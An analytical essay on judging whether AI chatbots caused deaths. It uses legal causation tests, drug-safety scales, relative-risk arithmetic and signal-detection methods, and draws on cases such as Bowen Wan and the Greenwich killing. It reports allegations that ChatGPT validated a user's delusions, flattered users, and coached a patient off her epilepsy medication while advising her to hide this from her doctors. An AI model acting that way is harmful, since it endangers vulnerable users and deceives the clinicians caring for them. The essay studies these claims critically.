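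American courts developed the substantial-factor test partly for cases in which each of several causes would have been enough on its own to produce the harm. Under this test, an AI system is a cause of a death if a reasonable person would take its contribution seriously, so the chatbot and the forum both count. California, where families have filed many of the suits against OpenAI, uses this test. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, traces it to a 1991 state Supreme Court decision, *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, and expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims over chatbots to be decided on causation.

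In practice, a Californian plaintiff normally has to pass the but-for test as well as the substantial-factor test, except where two causes were each sufficient to produce the harm. Under the state's standard jury instruction, conduct is usually not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened anyway. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), an appeal court held that a widower could not recover damages for a doctor's failure to diagnose his wife's cancer at a stage when she would probably have died regardless.

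English coroners use a looser test, asking whether something probably made a more than minimal contribution to the death. The best-known example involving technology is the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in November 2017. In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, including about 2,100 on depression, self-harm or suicide. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He said the material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

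Walker did not have to decide whether Molly would have lived without Instagram, and he could name her depression as a cause without ruling out the websites. This makes the test usable for suicides, where nobody can answer the but-for question with confidence. But it also makes the test broad. "More than minimal" is not a measurable amount, and a chatbot that someone in despair talked to every night for months will rarely seem trivial. A chatbot whose conversations kept a man alive for a year and then encouraged his suicide on one bad night would also meet the test, because it counts harmful contributions without subtracting helpful ones.

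An inquest cannot decide civil or criminal liability, and Instagram stayed in use after Walker's finding. Walker wrote to the companies and the government asking them to consider changes, such as separate platforms for adults and children. An official finding that a system contributed to a death leads to a halt only if someone has adopted a rule that requires it.

### When someone else makes the choice

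A system can be a but-for cause of a death without being its legal cause, because another person's decision came in between. Lawyers call such a decision a superseding cause. Courts generally ask whether the decision was foreseeable, and especially whether the risk that someone would act that way was what made the defendant's conduct careless.

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Teenagers racing after the disc jockey forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable even though the teenagers had chosen to drive recklessly, because the contest could be expected to produce a race through traffic.

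The killing of Suzanne Adams, who was 83, is a harder case. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her at her home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. He had come to believe that she was spying on him and trying to poison him. In conversations he posted online, ChatGPT agreed that his fears were justified and put his risk of delusion at "near zero". It also suggested ways to test whether his mother was a spy. Adams's estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that the chatbot had accepted each delusion and built on it.

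Whether ChatGPT was a but-for cause is uncertain. Police reports from late 2018 onwards describe Soelberg's drinking and suicide threats, and people develop delusions of persecution without any chatbot. But those reports are weak evidence that, without ChatGPT, he would have come to see his mother as a poisoner or attacked her. The order of the messages also matters. Soelberg seems to have raised the poisoning himself, and ChatGPT confirmed it, but the chatbot suggested testing her. If he had already decided to harm her before he discussed her with ChatGPT, its replies would matter much less.

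OpenAI could argue that a man's decision to kill his mother breaks the chain of causation even if ChatGPT influenced him. The estate's best answer, following *Weirum*, is that violence against Adams was one of the obvious dangers of confirming his belief, because a man convinced that a particular person is trying to kill him may attack that person. His state of mind also matters. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a suicide case, a California appeal court said that a person's own act breaks the chain if he could understand and control it, but not if the defendant's negligence had produced an impulse he couldn't control. A court might reason similarly about a killing driven by delusion. The argument would be weaker if the killer gave the chatbot no sign of what he planned, as OpenAI says of the Florida State University gunman.

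A medical examiner ruled Adams's death a homicide, which describes how she died but not what contributed to her son's beliefs. As in the case of the Florida State University gunman, legal responsibility doesn't determine whether to halt the system.

### The Bowen Wan case

No killer was involved in Bowen Wan's death, so any link to the chatbot is more direct, and the records are unusually detailed. The Indian Express' *When ChatGPT's medical advice led to tragedy*, a reprint of a New York Times report, draws on her conversations with ChatGPT. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to seek confirmation of its interpretation, though it quotes the messages at length.

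Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy. Her first medicine had stopped working after more than a decade, and doctors had discussed brain surgery. A newer drug, lamotrigine, had cut her seizures to a few a month, but she thought it slowed her speech and thinking. She was about to lose her job at Amazon and needed another quickly to stay in the United States.

In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about cutting her daily dose by a quarter to help with interviews, and it replied that this was reasonable and achievable. When she asked about halving the dose, and then how low she could go, it drafted new schedules. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents allege the plan reduced her dose to zero in about 25 days without any doctor's approval. They also allege that ChatGPT advised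 her to hide the plan from her doctors.

On 9 February she told ChatGPT about a seizure and difficulty speaking. The complaint, according to IBTimes UK, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to carry on. She took her last dose on about 10 February, and the medical examiner estimated that she died on 12 February. The certified cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). NDTV's *Woman Dies After Allegedly Reducing Epilepsy Medication On ChatGPT's Advice* explains that doctors use this term when someone with epilepsy dies suddenly and they can find no other cause. Nobody fully understands how SUDEP happens. Frequent, uncontrolled convulsive seizures are an important risk factor, but stopping medication doesn't always lead to it.

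The four tests give different results:

| Test | What an investigator would have to find | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sole cause | That nothing except ChatGPT led to her death | Fails, because epilepsy was also a cause |
| But-for | That she would have lived without ChatGPT's replies | Uncertain |
| Substantial factor | That the replies made a serious contribution, and normally that she would otherwise have lived | In California, largely depends on the but-for question |
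| More than minimal contribution | That the replies probably played a real part in her stopping the drug, and that stopping it probably played a real part in her death | Probably passes, if the reported logs are accurate |

The but-for question has two parts: whether stopping lamotrigine led to her death, and whether ChatGPT led her to stop.

The evidence that taking less of the drug contributed to her death is fairly strong. She reported a seizure three days before she died, while her dose was falling. The Hans India's *Parents sue OpenAI, allege ChatGPT urged daughter to stop epilepsy medication* gives her lamotrigine level after death as 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, about a fifth of the minimum therapeutic level. The level typically halves in roughly a day, so two days without a tablet would explain some of the fall, but a result that low fits weeks of reduction better. However, people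 with severe epilepsy also die of SUDEP (sudden unexpected death in epilepsy) while taking their medicine.

Whether ChatGPT led her to stop is harder to judge. The lower dose was her idea, and she had a strong motive for it. Her father knew she had sometimes changed her medication because of side effects. She might well have cut the dose by a quarter without any chatbot.

But a quarter is a long way from zero, and the rest of the reduction developed during the conversation. ChatGPT at first suggested that she consult a doctor, but within hours it was praising her for no longer relying on one. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, said that taking her off a drug that was clearly working would have been malpractice. She voiced concerns about the reduction at least 158 times, by the Times' count. This is perhaps the best evidence for the parents, because someone who keeps asking whether she is safe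 has not made up her mind, and a different answer might have sent her to a doctor.

She had also acted on ChatGPT's advice before. In 2025, when she was prescribed an antidepressant, ChatGPT told her she could take less than the prescribed dose. She suggested cutting the tablets without telling her doctor, ChatGPT agreed, and she did so a few days later. The episode shows both ChatGPT's influence and her willingness to keep things from a doctor.

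General research gives the parents some support. Business Standard describes a study in *Science* of 2,405 participants in which flattering replies left people more convinced that they were right. As Business Standard points out, such studies don't prove what caused Wan's death.

### What the logs leave out

The logs record what Wan asked, what ChatGPT replied and when. They include her account of what she took and how she felt, but can't confirm it. Her father remembers her saying in early February that she was cutting her dose by a quarter. If the schedule in the complaint is right, her dose was close to zero by then. She may have played down the reduction to him, he may have misremembered, or she may not have followed the schedule exactly. The logs also can't show whether she had a seizure on the night she died, or what she would have done if ChatGPT had refused to help.

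Other evidence could narrow these gaps. Pharmacy records and a count of the tablets left in her flat would help establish what she took. Refill dates from before 2023, when she began using ChatGPT, would show whether she was already stretching her prescriptions. Her search history could show whether she had looked for a schedule elsewhere. A blood test in January would have been valuable, but she reportedly refused it.

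OpenAI could also test whether a newer model would have responded differently. Wan used GPT-4o, and the company says that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. Engineers could give the messages from her last few days to the model that replaced GPT-4o many times and record how often it told her to get medical help. If it nearly always did, an earlier switch to that model might have saved her. The test wouldn't show whether she would have followed the advice, but OpenAI could look at what other users with epilepsy did after each kind of reply. It would learn more about ChatGPT's influence from several hundred people asking about the same drug than from one person's log.

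### Categories for drug reactions

Drug safety specialists judge individual cases on incomplete evidence all the time. The US Food and Drug Administration received more than two million reports of suspected adverse events in 2025, according to Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*. Instead of a yes or no, assessors often use a graded scale. The World Health Organization's main categories are these:

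| Category | Timing | Disease or other drugs | Stopping and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Can't explain the event | The patient responds plausibly when the drug stops, and the event returns on restarting if that test is needed |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain it | The patient responds as expected when the drug stops |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear |
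| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Offer plausible explanations | No evidence needed |
| Unassessable | The report is too incomplete or contradictory to judge, and nobody can complete it | | |

The scale also has a holding category for cases that await more data, and a "certain" case must involve a specific, recognisable medical event.

Stopping and restarting a drug provides strong evidence because it compares the patient with herself. If a rash clears when she stops the drug and returns when she takes it again, her genes and general health are poor explanations because they stayed the same throughout. A death rules out both tests, so a strict reading of the scale allows a rating no higher than "possible", since even "probable" requires improvement after the drug is withdrawn.

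It is also hard to attribute a single death to a drug, but a pathologist can sometimes find a toxic level in the blood or a typical injury to the liver. A conversation leaves no such trace in the body. Unlike a dose of a drug, it is also hard to repeat, because a chatbot may give a different reply to the same message and the company may have updated the model since.

Some cases come close to a restart. A lawsuit filed in November 2025 concerns a 48-year-old man who went to hospital with delusions that ChatGPT had allegedly caused. He later resumed using it and died by suicide. If his delusions faded when he stopped using the chatbot and returned when he resumed, that would be evidence that it contributed. But he had also stopped therapy, which could explain a relapse just as well.

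The Naranjo scale, another common method, rates causation by adding up points from ten questions. A total of 9 or more means a definite reaction, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. A death after chatbot use would get 2 points because it followed the exposure and 1 because it is objectively confirmed. It would get nothing for improvement on stopping, recurrence on restarting or a toxic level in the blood. If we also assume no conclusive earlier reports and no points from the questions about placebos, dose and past reactions, the rating depends on whether something else could have caused the death by itself. A yes subtracts one point, for a total of 2 ("possible"), while a no adds two, for a total of 5 ("probable").

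So the result depends on the assessor's view of other causes, which is also what people argue about in most chatbot cases. Lopez and colleagues found that other causes are hard to judge consistently even for drugs. They compared an AI-assisted assessor's scores with an expert consensus on 1,562 pairs of drugs and events. The scores for alternative causes agreed 85 per cent of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 80 per cent. For objective evidence, agreement was close to perfect after correcting for chance. The study didn't measure how often experts disagree with each other, so it is only indirect evidence of how reliably they would judge suicides.

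### The probability of causation

Population data can put a number on a single case. Let r₀ be the yearly risk of death among a chatbot's users if they had not used it, and r₁ their risk with it. Among N users we expect N × r₁ deaths, of which N × (r₁ − r₀) are excess. If we pick one of the deaths at random, the chance that it is one of the excess ones is

> (r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = (RR − 1) / RR

where RR is the relative risk, r₁ / r₀. Lawyers and epidemiologists call this the probability of causation. Here is what it gives for a group that would have had 100 deaths without the chatbot, together with what a rule would count if it accepted only deaths that the chatbot more likely than not caused:

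| Relative risk | Deaths among users | Excess deaths | Probability of causation | Deaths counted by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 110 | 10 | 9% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 2.5 | 250 | 150 | 60% | 250 |

A rule that attributes users' deaths to an AI system only if it more than doubles their risk of dying would count none of the deaths at a relative risk of 1.5, although a third of them are excess. If 250 users died at a relative risk of 2.5, the rule would count all of them, although 100 would have died anyway. Some American courts have used this threshold. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court rejected claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, partly because the plaintiffs could not show that it more than doubled the risk.

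The threshold makes no sense for deciding whether to halt a system, whatever its merits in a claim for damages, because at a relative risk of 1.5 it excludes 50 excess deaths. A regulator that wants to add up individual cases could count each of the 150 deaths as a third of a death, which gives the correct total of 50.

The formula has a deeper problem, which the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins described in *Conceptual problems in the definition and interpretation of attributable fractions* (1988) and later explained to lawyers. Excess deaths differ from deaths that the exposure caused, which may be much more numerous.

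One reason is timing. Suppose a chatbot's encouragement leads some people to die by suicide in March who would otherwise have done so in December. The yearly total doesn't change, so the relative risk for the year is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, even though the chatbot caused each of these people to die nine months earlier.

Another reason is that benefits can hide harms. Suppose 100 users would have died without the chatbot, which saves 40 of them but causes 60 other deaths. There are then 120 deaths and the relative risk is 1.2, so the formula gives one in six, although the chatbot caused half of the deaths. The net figure of 20 is the right one if the operator can only switch the whole chatbot off or leave it on. If the operator could remove the behaviour that kills people and keep the behaviour that saves them, it could prevent all 60 deaths.

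The formula therefore gives a minimum, provided that the relative risk reflects the chatbot's effect and not how distressed its users already were. Without further assumptions, a relative risk of 1.5 is compatible with any probability from one third to 1. A probability of 1 would require the chatbot to have saved everyone who would otherwise have died and to have killed 150 others. That is implausible, but the death rates alone don't rule it out.

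Like an overall death rate, the formula's result can hide differences between groups. A relative risk of 1.5 for all users might combine 1.2 for adults with 3 for teenagers, and the probability for a teenager's death would then be two thirds. Evidence from the case should change the probability further. The same average covers a user who asked only for recipes and one who spent weeks discussing his own death with the chatbot, but the probability should be higher for the second user's death.

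Nobody has a reliable relative risk for chatbots and suicide to put into the formula, but there is one for part of the Wan case. Philippe Ryvlin and colleagues (2011) pooled 112 randomised trials in which patients with hard-to-control epilepsy added either a new drug or a placebo to their treatment. The rate of definite or probable sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) was 0.9 per 1,000 patients a year among those on effective doses and 6.9 among those on placebo. This gives a relative risk of about 7.7 and a probability of causation of about 87 per cent. The figure is rough, because the trials recorded only around twenty such deaths and adding a drug is not the reverse of withdrawing one.

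If it applied to Wan, there would be an 87 per cent chance that she would have lived had she stayed on lamotrigine. To attribute her death to ChatGPT, we have to multiply this by the chance that she would have stayed on the drug without the chatbot's replies. The product exceeds 50 per cent only if that chance is above about 57 per cent. An investigator who put it at 50 per cent would get 43 per cent and would have to find against her parents, despite thinking it very likely that the withdrawal killed her. The calculation also treats her choice as all or nothing. If she would have cut her dose by a quarter anyway, we should compare against that smaller reduction, whose risk nobody has measured.

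### How definitions change the total

The number of deaths attributed to a defect can depend heavily on the test used to attribute them. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million vehicles because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The company counted 13 deaths, while the compensation fund it set up, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, accepted claims for 124 deaths.

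Both counts concerned the same switch. General Motors counted only people killed in frontal crashes in which the airbags failed to inflate. The fund also considered other types of crash and people outside the car, and it ignored a driver's drinking or speeding if the switch was a substantial cause. Even with these broader criteria, it accepted only 399 of 4,343 claims for death or injury. It may also have missed deaths, because it could judge only those for which somebody applied.

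A rule that required 50 deaths would have been triggered by the fund's count but not by the company's. But the fund finished its work in 2015, more than a year after the recall began, so a regulator who waited for its better count would have left the cars on the road until then.

Chatbot tallies vary for similar reasons. Six people died in the cases of Adam Raine, the Greenwich killing, Bowen Wan and Florida State University. The count falls to three if it includes only people who used the chatbot themselves (Raine, Soelberg and Wan), to two if it includes only suicides, and apparently to zero if it requires a public finding by a court or coroner that the chatbot contributed. A single attack can also add more deaths to a tally than many other cases combined. The February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, led to eight deaths, and OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account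 months earlier. Whether to count those eight depends on whether using a chatbot at some point before an attack is enough.

Official documents don't use a common rule either. In December 2025, West Virginia Attorney General J.B. McCuskey co-led a letter from 42 attorneys general to AI companies. Legal Newsline's *McCuskey, others want AI companies to protect children* lists six deaths involving chatbots from several companies. One of the dead was a 76-year-old New Jersey man who fell while hurrying to meet a chatbot persona that had told him it was real. His death could meet the but-for test, but a list of suicides would exclude it.

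Ten months later, West Virginia was among eight states that sued OpenAI, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports, and its complaint reportedly cites 24 deaths. Even if that figure is right, we can't infer that deaths quadrupled. The letter gave examples and was not presented as a complete list, and publicity around early lawsuits may have prompted more families to check old phones. Before using the figure of 24 in a halting rule, a regulator would need to know the names, which chatbot each person used, and whether the total includes people killed by users.

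The number of lawsuits doesn't show how many deaths an AI system caused. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports dozens of private suits against OpenAI, but these include suits over mental health crises in which nobody died. The Hans India reports that of seven suits families filed in November 2025, four concerned suicides and three delusions.

Incident databases count incidents rather than individual deaths. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth*, an entry in its public AI incident monitor, groups several deaths and other harms under one heading. Its machine-written summary describes the link to the deaths as an allegation, but the machine-written labels below classify the harm as one that chatbots "directly or indirectly" led to, based on press articles. Anyone counting from this database would record several deaths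 reported by families as one incident, and would attribute it to AI before any court had decided.

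## What a pattern of unconfirmed reports can show

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and they die by suicide at about the world rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year. Even if the chatbot had no effect on any of them, 108,000 would die by suicide each year:

> 1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000

That is almost 300 a day. If the chatbot raised or lowered the risk by 1 per cent, about 1,080 more or fewer people would die each year, and nobody could see the difference in a list of cases. A few dozen reported deaths are compatible with a chatbot that adds a thousand deaths a year, prevents a thousand, or makes no difference.

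The inputs are rough. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) gives ChatGPT 900 million weekly users, which would lower the baseline to 81,000. The rate of 9 is rounded from the World Health Organization (WHO) figure for 2021, which IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives as 8.9, adjusted for differences in age between countries. But chatbot users aren't a random sample of the world. OpenAI excludes children under 13, who very rarely die by suicide, and many users live in countries with above-average rates. At the American rate of about 14 per 100,000, the baseline would be 168,000.

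The death counts are uncertain too. According to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, 97 of the 183 countries it covers lack death records good enough to use directly, so statisticians have to estimate their suicide rates with models. These countries account for about 61 per cent of the world's suicides.

If we knew the baseline exactly, 1,080 extra deaths would stand out, because chance usually moves a yearly total of 108,000 by only a few hundred. But the WHO rate fell from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000 between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Among 1.2 billion people, a change of that size is about 1,200 deaths a year, so ordinary drift in the rate could hide all the extra deaths.

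National trends can still rule out a very large effect. The Cato Institute (2026), an American think tank, points out that the US suicide rate levelled off and fell slightly after 2018 while chatbots spread. It argues that the rate should have risen with chatbot use if chatbots were a meaningful driver of adolescent suicide. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), a survey of American adolescents and young adults, found that a fifth used chatbots for mental health advice. If that had doubled their risk, suicides in the age group would be at least 20 per cent higher, which would be hard to miss. But a rise of 2 or 3 per cent could easily go unnoticed, because the rate often moves that much for other reasons.

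### Suicidal conversations are common

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 1.2 billion users, that is 1.8 million people a week. At the baseline rate, about 2,100 users would die by suicide in the same week. Even if all of them had such a conversation that week, only about 1 in 870 of the people who had one would die by suicide that week.

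Most such conversations don't precede a death, but many deaths would follow one even if the chatbot were harmless. Suppose that people who write these things have 100 times the average risk of suicide. About 310 of the 1.8 million would then die within the week, or some 16,000 over a year. If 1 per cent of their conversations happened to contain a seriously bad reply, then after about 160 deaths a year relatives could find a bad reply from the last week of life, although no reply had caused any of the deaths. The factor of 100 and the 1 per cent are invented, but any plausible figures would give a large number of such coincidences.

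OpenAI calls the 0.15 per cent an initial estimate and warns that small differences in measurement matter when something is so rare. If its detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, about two-thirds of the 0.15 per cent would be errors. Outsiders have little other data. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (November 2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots in distress, still relied on the same figure more than a year later.

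### Newspaper stories and reports to a support group

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a 2026 review by Chung, Bernier and Hudon, covers 36 cases in which news stories reported that someone's mental health had worsened after they used a chatbot. The 71 articles about these cases came from a Google News search and were published between September 2025 and January 2026. Two people coded each article, but nobody checked the stories against medical or court records, because the aim was to describe the coverage.

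Of the 61 articles with complete coding, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and one relied mainly on police or medical documents. These are counts of articles, though the review's abstract at one point calls them cases. The 35 articles about a suicide may concern far fewer than 35 people, because several outlets often covered the same death.

Journalists usually hedged about cause. They most often used the word "alleged", in 33 articles, while in five they wrote that a chatbot "caused" the harm. But they acknowledged another possible explanation in only 4 of the 71 articles, and in 38 they gave no clear account of the person's psychiatric history. Twenty articles placed the harm within 48 hours of the person using the chatbot. For someone who uses a chatbot every day, this timing is little evidence of cause, because they will have used it within 48 hours of anything that happens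 to them.

Chung and colleagues think the consistency of the stories points to a credible risk. That consistency would be persuasive if the stories were independent, but lawsuits featured in 42 of the 45 articles coded for legal action. Lawyers consult earlier complaints when they write new ones, and journalists look for cases that resemble those already in the news.

Morrin and colleagues instead analysed reports collected by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them or their relatives. The group gathered the reports through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After discarding duplicates and reports with too little detail, the researchers had 185, of which 95 came from users and 90 from people who knew them. A pair of clinicians coded each report. They found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and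 in 50 of these the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Four reports, all second-hand, described a suicide.

The clinicians agreed perfectly about which reports described a suicide, but much less about whether the chatbot had encouraged harm (kappa 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). An operator would need to know how the chatbot behaved, and even trained readers often differed about that.

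The two collections give very different impressions of the problem:

| | News articles | Support-group reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 40 of 61 | At least 4 of 185 |
| About someone under 18 | 21 of 71 | 13 of 185 |
| Most prominent harm | Suicide | Delusions |
| Involved ChatGPT | 51 of 71 | 126 of 185 |

Neither the news stories nor the support group's reports show what usually happens to users, because journalists choose shocking deaths and support groups attract people who need support. The news stories are mostly about people who died, often teenagers. The people in the support group's reports have a median age of 35 and had typically come to believe that the chatbot was conscious. ChatGPT's large share of both collections may only reflect how many people use it.

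The dates in the support-group reports are more suggestive. Of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm, most put it between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update that April and also let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. They accept that the cluster may only reflect growing use. The timing of the form could also explain it, because the form opened in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent troubles most easily, and closed before many families would have recognised problems that began that winter. Researchers could test whether the GPT-4o update was responsible by separating the reports by chatbot. If it was, the cluster should be much weaker among people who used other products, although the 86 dated reports are probably too few to show this.

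### Health records and surveys

Health records can include cases that no family has reported to a journalist or a support group. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study of 53,974 psychiatric patients. The researchers searched staff notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. They found mentions in the notes of 126 patients and judged 38 patients' notes compatible with harm from a chatbot. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, and six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in apparently constructive ways.

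These numbers don't give a rate, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots. Mentions became more common over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, told Healthcare in Europe that part of the increase probably came from greater awareness among staff. He also thinks most cases are missing from the records, which is plausible given how rarely staff may have asked. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* reports a much smaller audit at a Nigerian clinic, where patients were asked about chatbots. Three of 12 patients with AI-related stress said that their suicidal thoughts had worsened after distressing exchanges with a chatbot. With so few patients, the true share could be anywhere from 9 to 53 per cent, and the audit had no comparison group either.

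Surveys have comparison groups but measure milder outcomes. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, found that people who used AI more reported more symptoms of depression. They questioned everyone only once, so they couldn't tell whether the AI use or the symptoms came first. When researchers followed 3,109 American adults between June 2024 and January 2025, frequent use made no clear difference, with an estimated effect of 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression scale (95 per cent interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher). This is better evidence, although five in six of the original participants didn't return for the follow-up. But it is weak evidence about suicide, because the average depression score would hardly move if a chatbot made one user in 10,000 suicidal.

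Comparing suicide rates directly would also be misleading unless researchers accounted for how distressed people already were. Ueda et al. (2026) found that the odds of heavy AI use for mental health support were 2.4 times as high among people with suicidal thoughts as among those without. Suppose that 11 per cent of heavy users and 5 per cent of other people have suicidal thoughts, which roughly fits that result, and that such thoughts multiply the risk of suicide by ten. Heavy users would then die by suicide nearly 40 per cent more often than other people even if the chatbot had no effect.

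### How drug regulators find a signal

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Doctors, companies and patients report suspected side effects, but regulators usually don't know how many people took the drug or how many reactions went unreported. They therefore look for drugs where one kind of harm makes up an unusually high proportion of the drug's reports.

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Here is how it would work on an invented register of complaints about chatbots:

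| | Reports of suicide or self-harm | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

> (12 / 120) / (40 / 2,000) = 10% / 2% = 5

Suicide and self-harm make up five times as large a share of the reports about chatbot A as of the reports about its rivals. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 2.7 to 9.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (2001), Evans, Waller and Davis proposed counting a result as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, is at least 4. Chatbot A easily meets all three criteria, with 12 reports, a ratio of 5 and a chi-squared of about 27.

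A regulator would then read the 12 reports, look for duplicates and other causes, and decide whether to ask for a proper study. It wouldn't conclude that chatbot A is five times as dangerous. If chatbot A has a million users, we would expect 90 of them to die by suicide in a year at the world rate. The 12 reports could be a small part of the deaths among its users, so they don't show whether the total is unusually high.

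Publicity can change the ratio without any change in deaths. If a television programme about chatbot A prompts 12 more families to report deaths that had already happened, the ratio rises from 5 to 9. If the programme is about a rival, and 120 families report deaths linked to that rival, the ratio for chatbot A falls to about 1.3 and the signal disappears. Complaints about other matters can also hide the signal. If chatbot A raises its price and 380 users complain, its ratio drops to 1.2.

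Publicity can increase reports of side effects, as happened in New Zealand after the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid drug, changed its inactive ingredients in 2007. The active ingredient stayed the same. Regulators had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous thirty years, but they received more than a thousand in the next year and a half, as newspapers and television covered the complaints. Faasse and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported during a health scare*, found that after television items about the drug, reports rose particularly for the symptoms the programmes had mentioned.

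A ratio computed from news articles depends on which cases journalists choose to cover. In the articles that Chung and colleagues collected, 8 of the 10 about Character.AI concerned a suicide, compared with 27 of the 51 about ChatGPT, so the share was 1.5 times as high for Character.AI. But all ten Character.AI articles were about minors, and the minors journalists write about are mostly ones who have died.

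### Checking every month

A regulator watching a chatbot would want to check deaths as they come in rather than wait for a year's total. But repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Applying an ordinary 5 per cent significance test ten times to accumulating data gives about a 19 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result when nothing is wrong.

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a solution in the 1940s, now called the sequential probability ratio test. After each batch of data, it compares how likely the deaths would be if the chatbot had doubled the risk with how likely they would be if it had no effect. If n people have died and we expected E deaths at the baseline rate, the logarithm of that ratio is

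> score = n × ln 2 − E

Suppose the regulator accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real doubling of the risk. It raises the alarm if the score reaches ln(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77, concludes that the risk hasn't doubled if the score falls to ln(0.20 / 0.95) = −1.56, and keeps monitoring while the score is between the two.

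Take 240,000 users and an invented baseline of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, which gives two expected deaths a month:

| Month | Expected deaths so far | Deaths so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 3.09 |

The alarm comes in month 4. An ordinary test at the 5 per cent level would have raised it in month 3, since 11 or more deaths would occur by chance only about 4 per cent of the time when we expect six. This test takes a month longer because it allows for repeated checks. If only six people had died by month 3, the score would have been −1.84, and the regulator could have stopped worrying about a doubling. But it couldn't have dismissed a rise of 20 per cent, because this version of the test isn't designed to detect one. Researchers who monitor vaccines in the United States have used a variant that doesn't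 require them to choose the size of the increase beforehand.

This works only if the regulator can count the deaths and the users. Suppose it counts reports from families instead. Twenty users die each month, and families report one death in ten, so it expects two reports a month. Then a widely publicised lawsuit leads families to report one death in five. After four months the regulator has 16 reports instead of the expected eight, and the alarm goes off as in the table, although the number of deaths each month has not risen.

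Using the wrong number of users is just as damaging. If the chatbot had grown to 480,000 users without the regulator knowing, 16 deaths in four months would be the expected number. The correct score would be −4.9, which is strong evidence against a doubling. Popular chatbots have grown fast enough for this to happen, so a company that wants fair monitoring has good reason to publish how many people use each version.

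### What incident databases count

Public databases of AI incidents have the same distortions, and some also use categories that require a judgement about cause. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event in which one could plausibly do so. A death whose cause is disputed fits neither category well. Drug regulators avoid this problem by collecting reports of suspected reactions, which do not require anyone to establish the cause.

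The Danish study shows how a suspicion can come to be reported as a finding. The researchers wrote that the notes were by no means evidence of a causal effect. Yet OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, includes a machine-written explanation that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. The entry describes a study of 54,000 patients, and a reader could easily miss that only 38 had notes suggesting harm.

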